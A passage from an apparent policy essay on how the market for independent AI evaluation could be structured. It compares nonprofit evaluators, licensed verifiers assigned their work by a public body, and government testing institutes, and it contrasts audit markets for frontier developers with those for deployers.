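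METR's $71 million and its access inside Anthropic are early signs that specialists like METR can grow. The evidence would be stronger if a developer renewed a nonprofit's access after the nonprofit's report had delayed a launch.

These evaluators depend on a few donors and developers, and they also face a political risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. A politician who distrusts the movement may ignore a warning from such an evaluator even if the tests behind it are sound. The warning would be harder to dismiss if evaluators with different backgrounds reached the same conclusion.

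### Licensed verifiers with assigned work

A public body could license evaluators, choose one for each job, and pay it from a common fund. This would require a law that gives evaluators a right of access and stops developers from choosing their own evaluators. Honest small firms would gain a lot, because they wouldn't need to be popular with developers or well known to the public. Careful large firms might gain too. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the auditing industry, argues that a credible market keeps careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

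The licensing body would be the weak point. If its rules were slow to change, evaluators might spend their time on outdated tests, particularly as AI systems are advancing faster than the methods for evaluating them, a problem that Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* raises. The body might also favour established firms, which would know its rules and staff best. Assigned evaluators would have less reason to do more than the minimum, since good work wouldn't win them more clients unless the body rewarded it.

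American lawmakers are interested in licensing, but most of the laws and bills so far let the developer choose the evaluator. A pilot that assigned evaluators, even for a few models, would be an early sign of this market.

### Government testing

Governments are most likely to test models themselves when the danger is great and the information is secret. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of nine auditing systems in other industries, which found that public bodies, or private ones they appointed, tended to be more involved in such cases, though this sometimes reduced efficiency. They propose that government institutes build tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. For tests that rely on unclassified biology, they propose that governments fund several outside groups and possibly require developers to build some tests too.

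If government institutes became the main testers, governments with strong institutes would gain influence over developers, and contractors with security clearance would gain work. Developers might prefer one official test to several private ones. In January 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, so it was already larger than any nonprofit evaluator. Further signs of this shift would be a legal duty for developers to submit models for testing, government power to delay their release, and institute salaries high enough to keep experts.

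A budget cut could quickly undo all this, which is why Thurnherr and colleagues warn against letting a government institute become a "single point of failure". Many countries would also depend on a few others for testing. In the joint exercises that Adan and colleagues studied, the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models, so a country that contributes only questions or translations has to trust the results it gets back.

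### Different markets for developers and deployers

Developers and deployers could support different market structures even if they spent similar amounts on outside evaluation. Suppose six developers each spend $30 million a year, for a total of $180 million, and 10,000 deployers each spend $20,000, for a total of $200 million. The deployers' spending could support 200 firms, each with 50 clients and $1 million in revenue. A firm that lost one client would keep 98 per cent of its income. If one developer stopped buying outside evaluation, however, the firms serving developers would together lose a sixth of their revenue.

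A firm with $1 million in revenue can't afford a secure laboratory or months of work inside an AI developer, but it can test a hospital's chatbot or a bank's loan assistant, especially if free software and cheap AI models do the repetitive work. Organizations that deploy AI are therefore likely to have a lot of choice, low prices and uneven quality, much as buyers of SOC 2 reports do. Many won't buy outside assurance at all, because their own staff and the tools that come with the model will seem good enough.

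Governments might divide this work the way Europe does for consumer products. For most goods, the manufacturer tests the product against agreed standards, declares that it complies, and accepts legal responsibility if it doesn't. For high-risk goods, an accredited outside body has to check the design and run tests. A similar rule for deployers would let a company certify its own email assistant but require an outside check of a tool that screens job applicants. Demand for outside firms would then depend mostly on which uses the law required them to check.

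For frontier models, a mixture seems most likely over the next few years. Developers will keep routine testing in-house, large firms will probably do most of the audits that laws and the Accord require, and nonprofits will do much of the investigation inside developers. Governments will keep the classified tests. Licensed verifiers who are assigned their work would fix more of the conflicts of interest than any of these arrangements, but they need the most legislation, so they will probably arrive last, if at all. A disaster that a developer's own auditor had failed to foresee could bring them sooner, as Enron's collapse sped up the regulation of accountants.

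The two markets will still affect each other. A large firm that audits developers could use its reputation to win work from deployers, and that income would make it less dependent on any one developer. Deployers' evaluators will also need to know what others have found about the underlying model. If frontier audits stay mostly secret, thousands of small firms will have to repeat basic tests or take the developer's word for the results.
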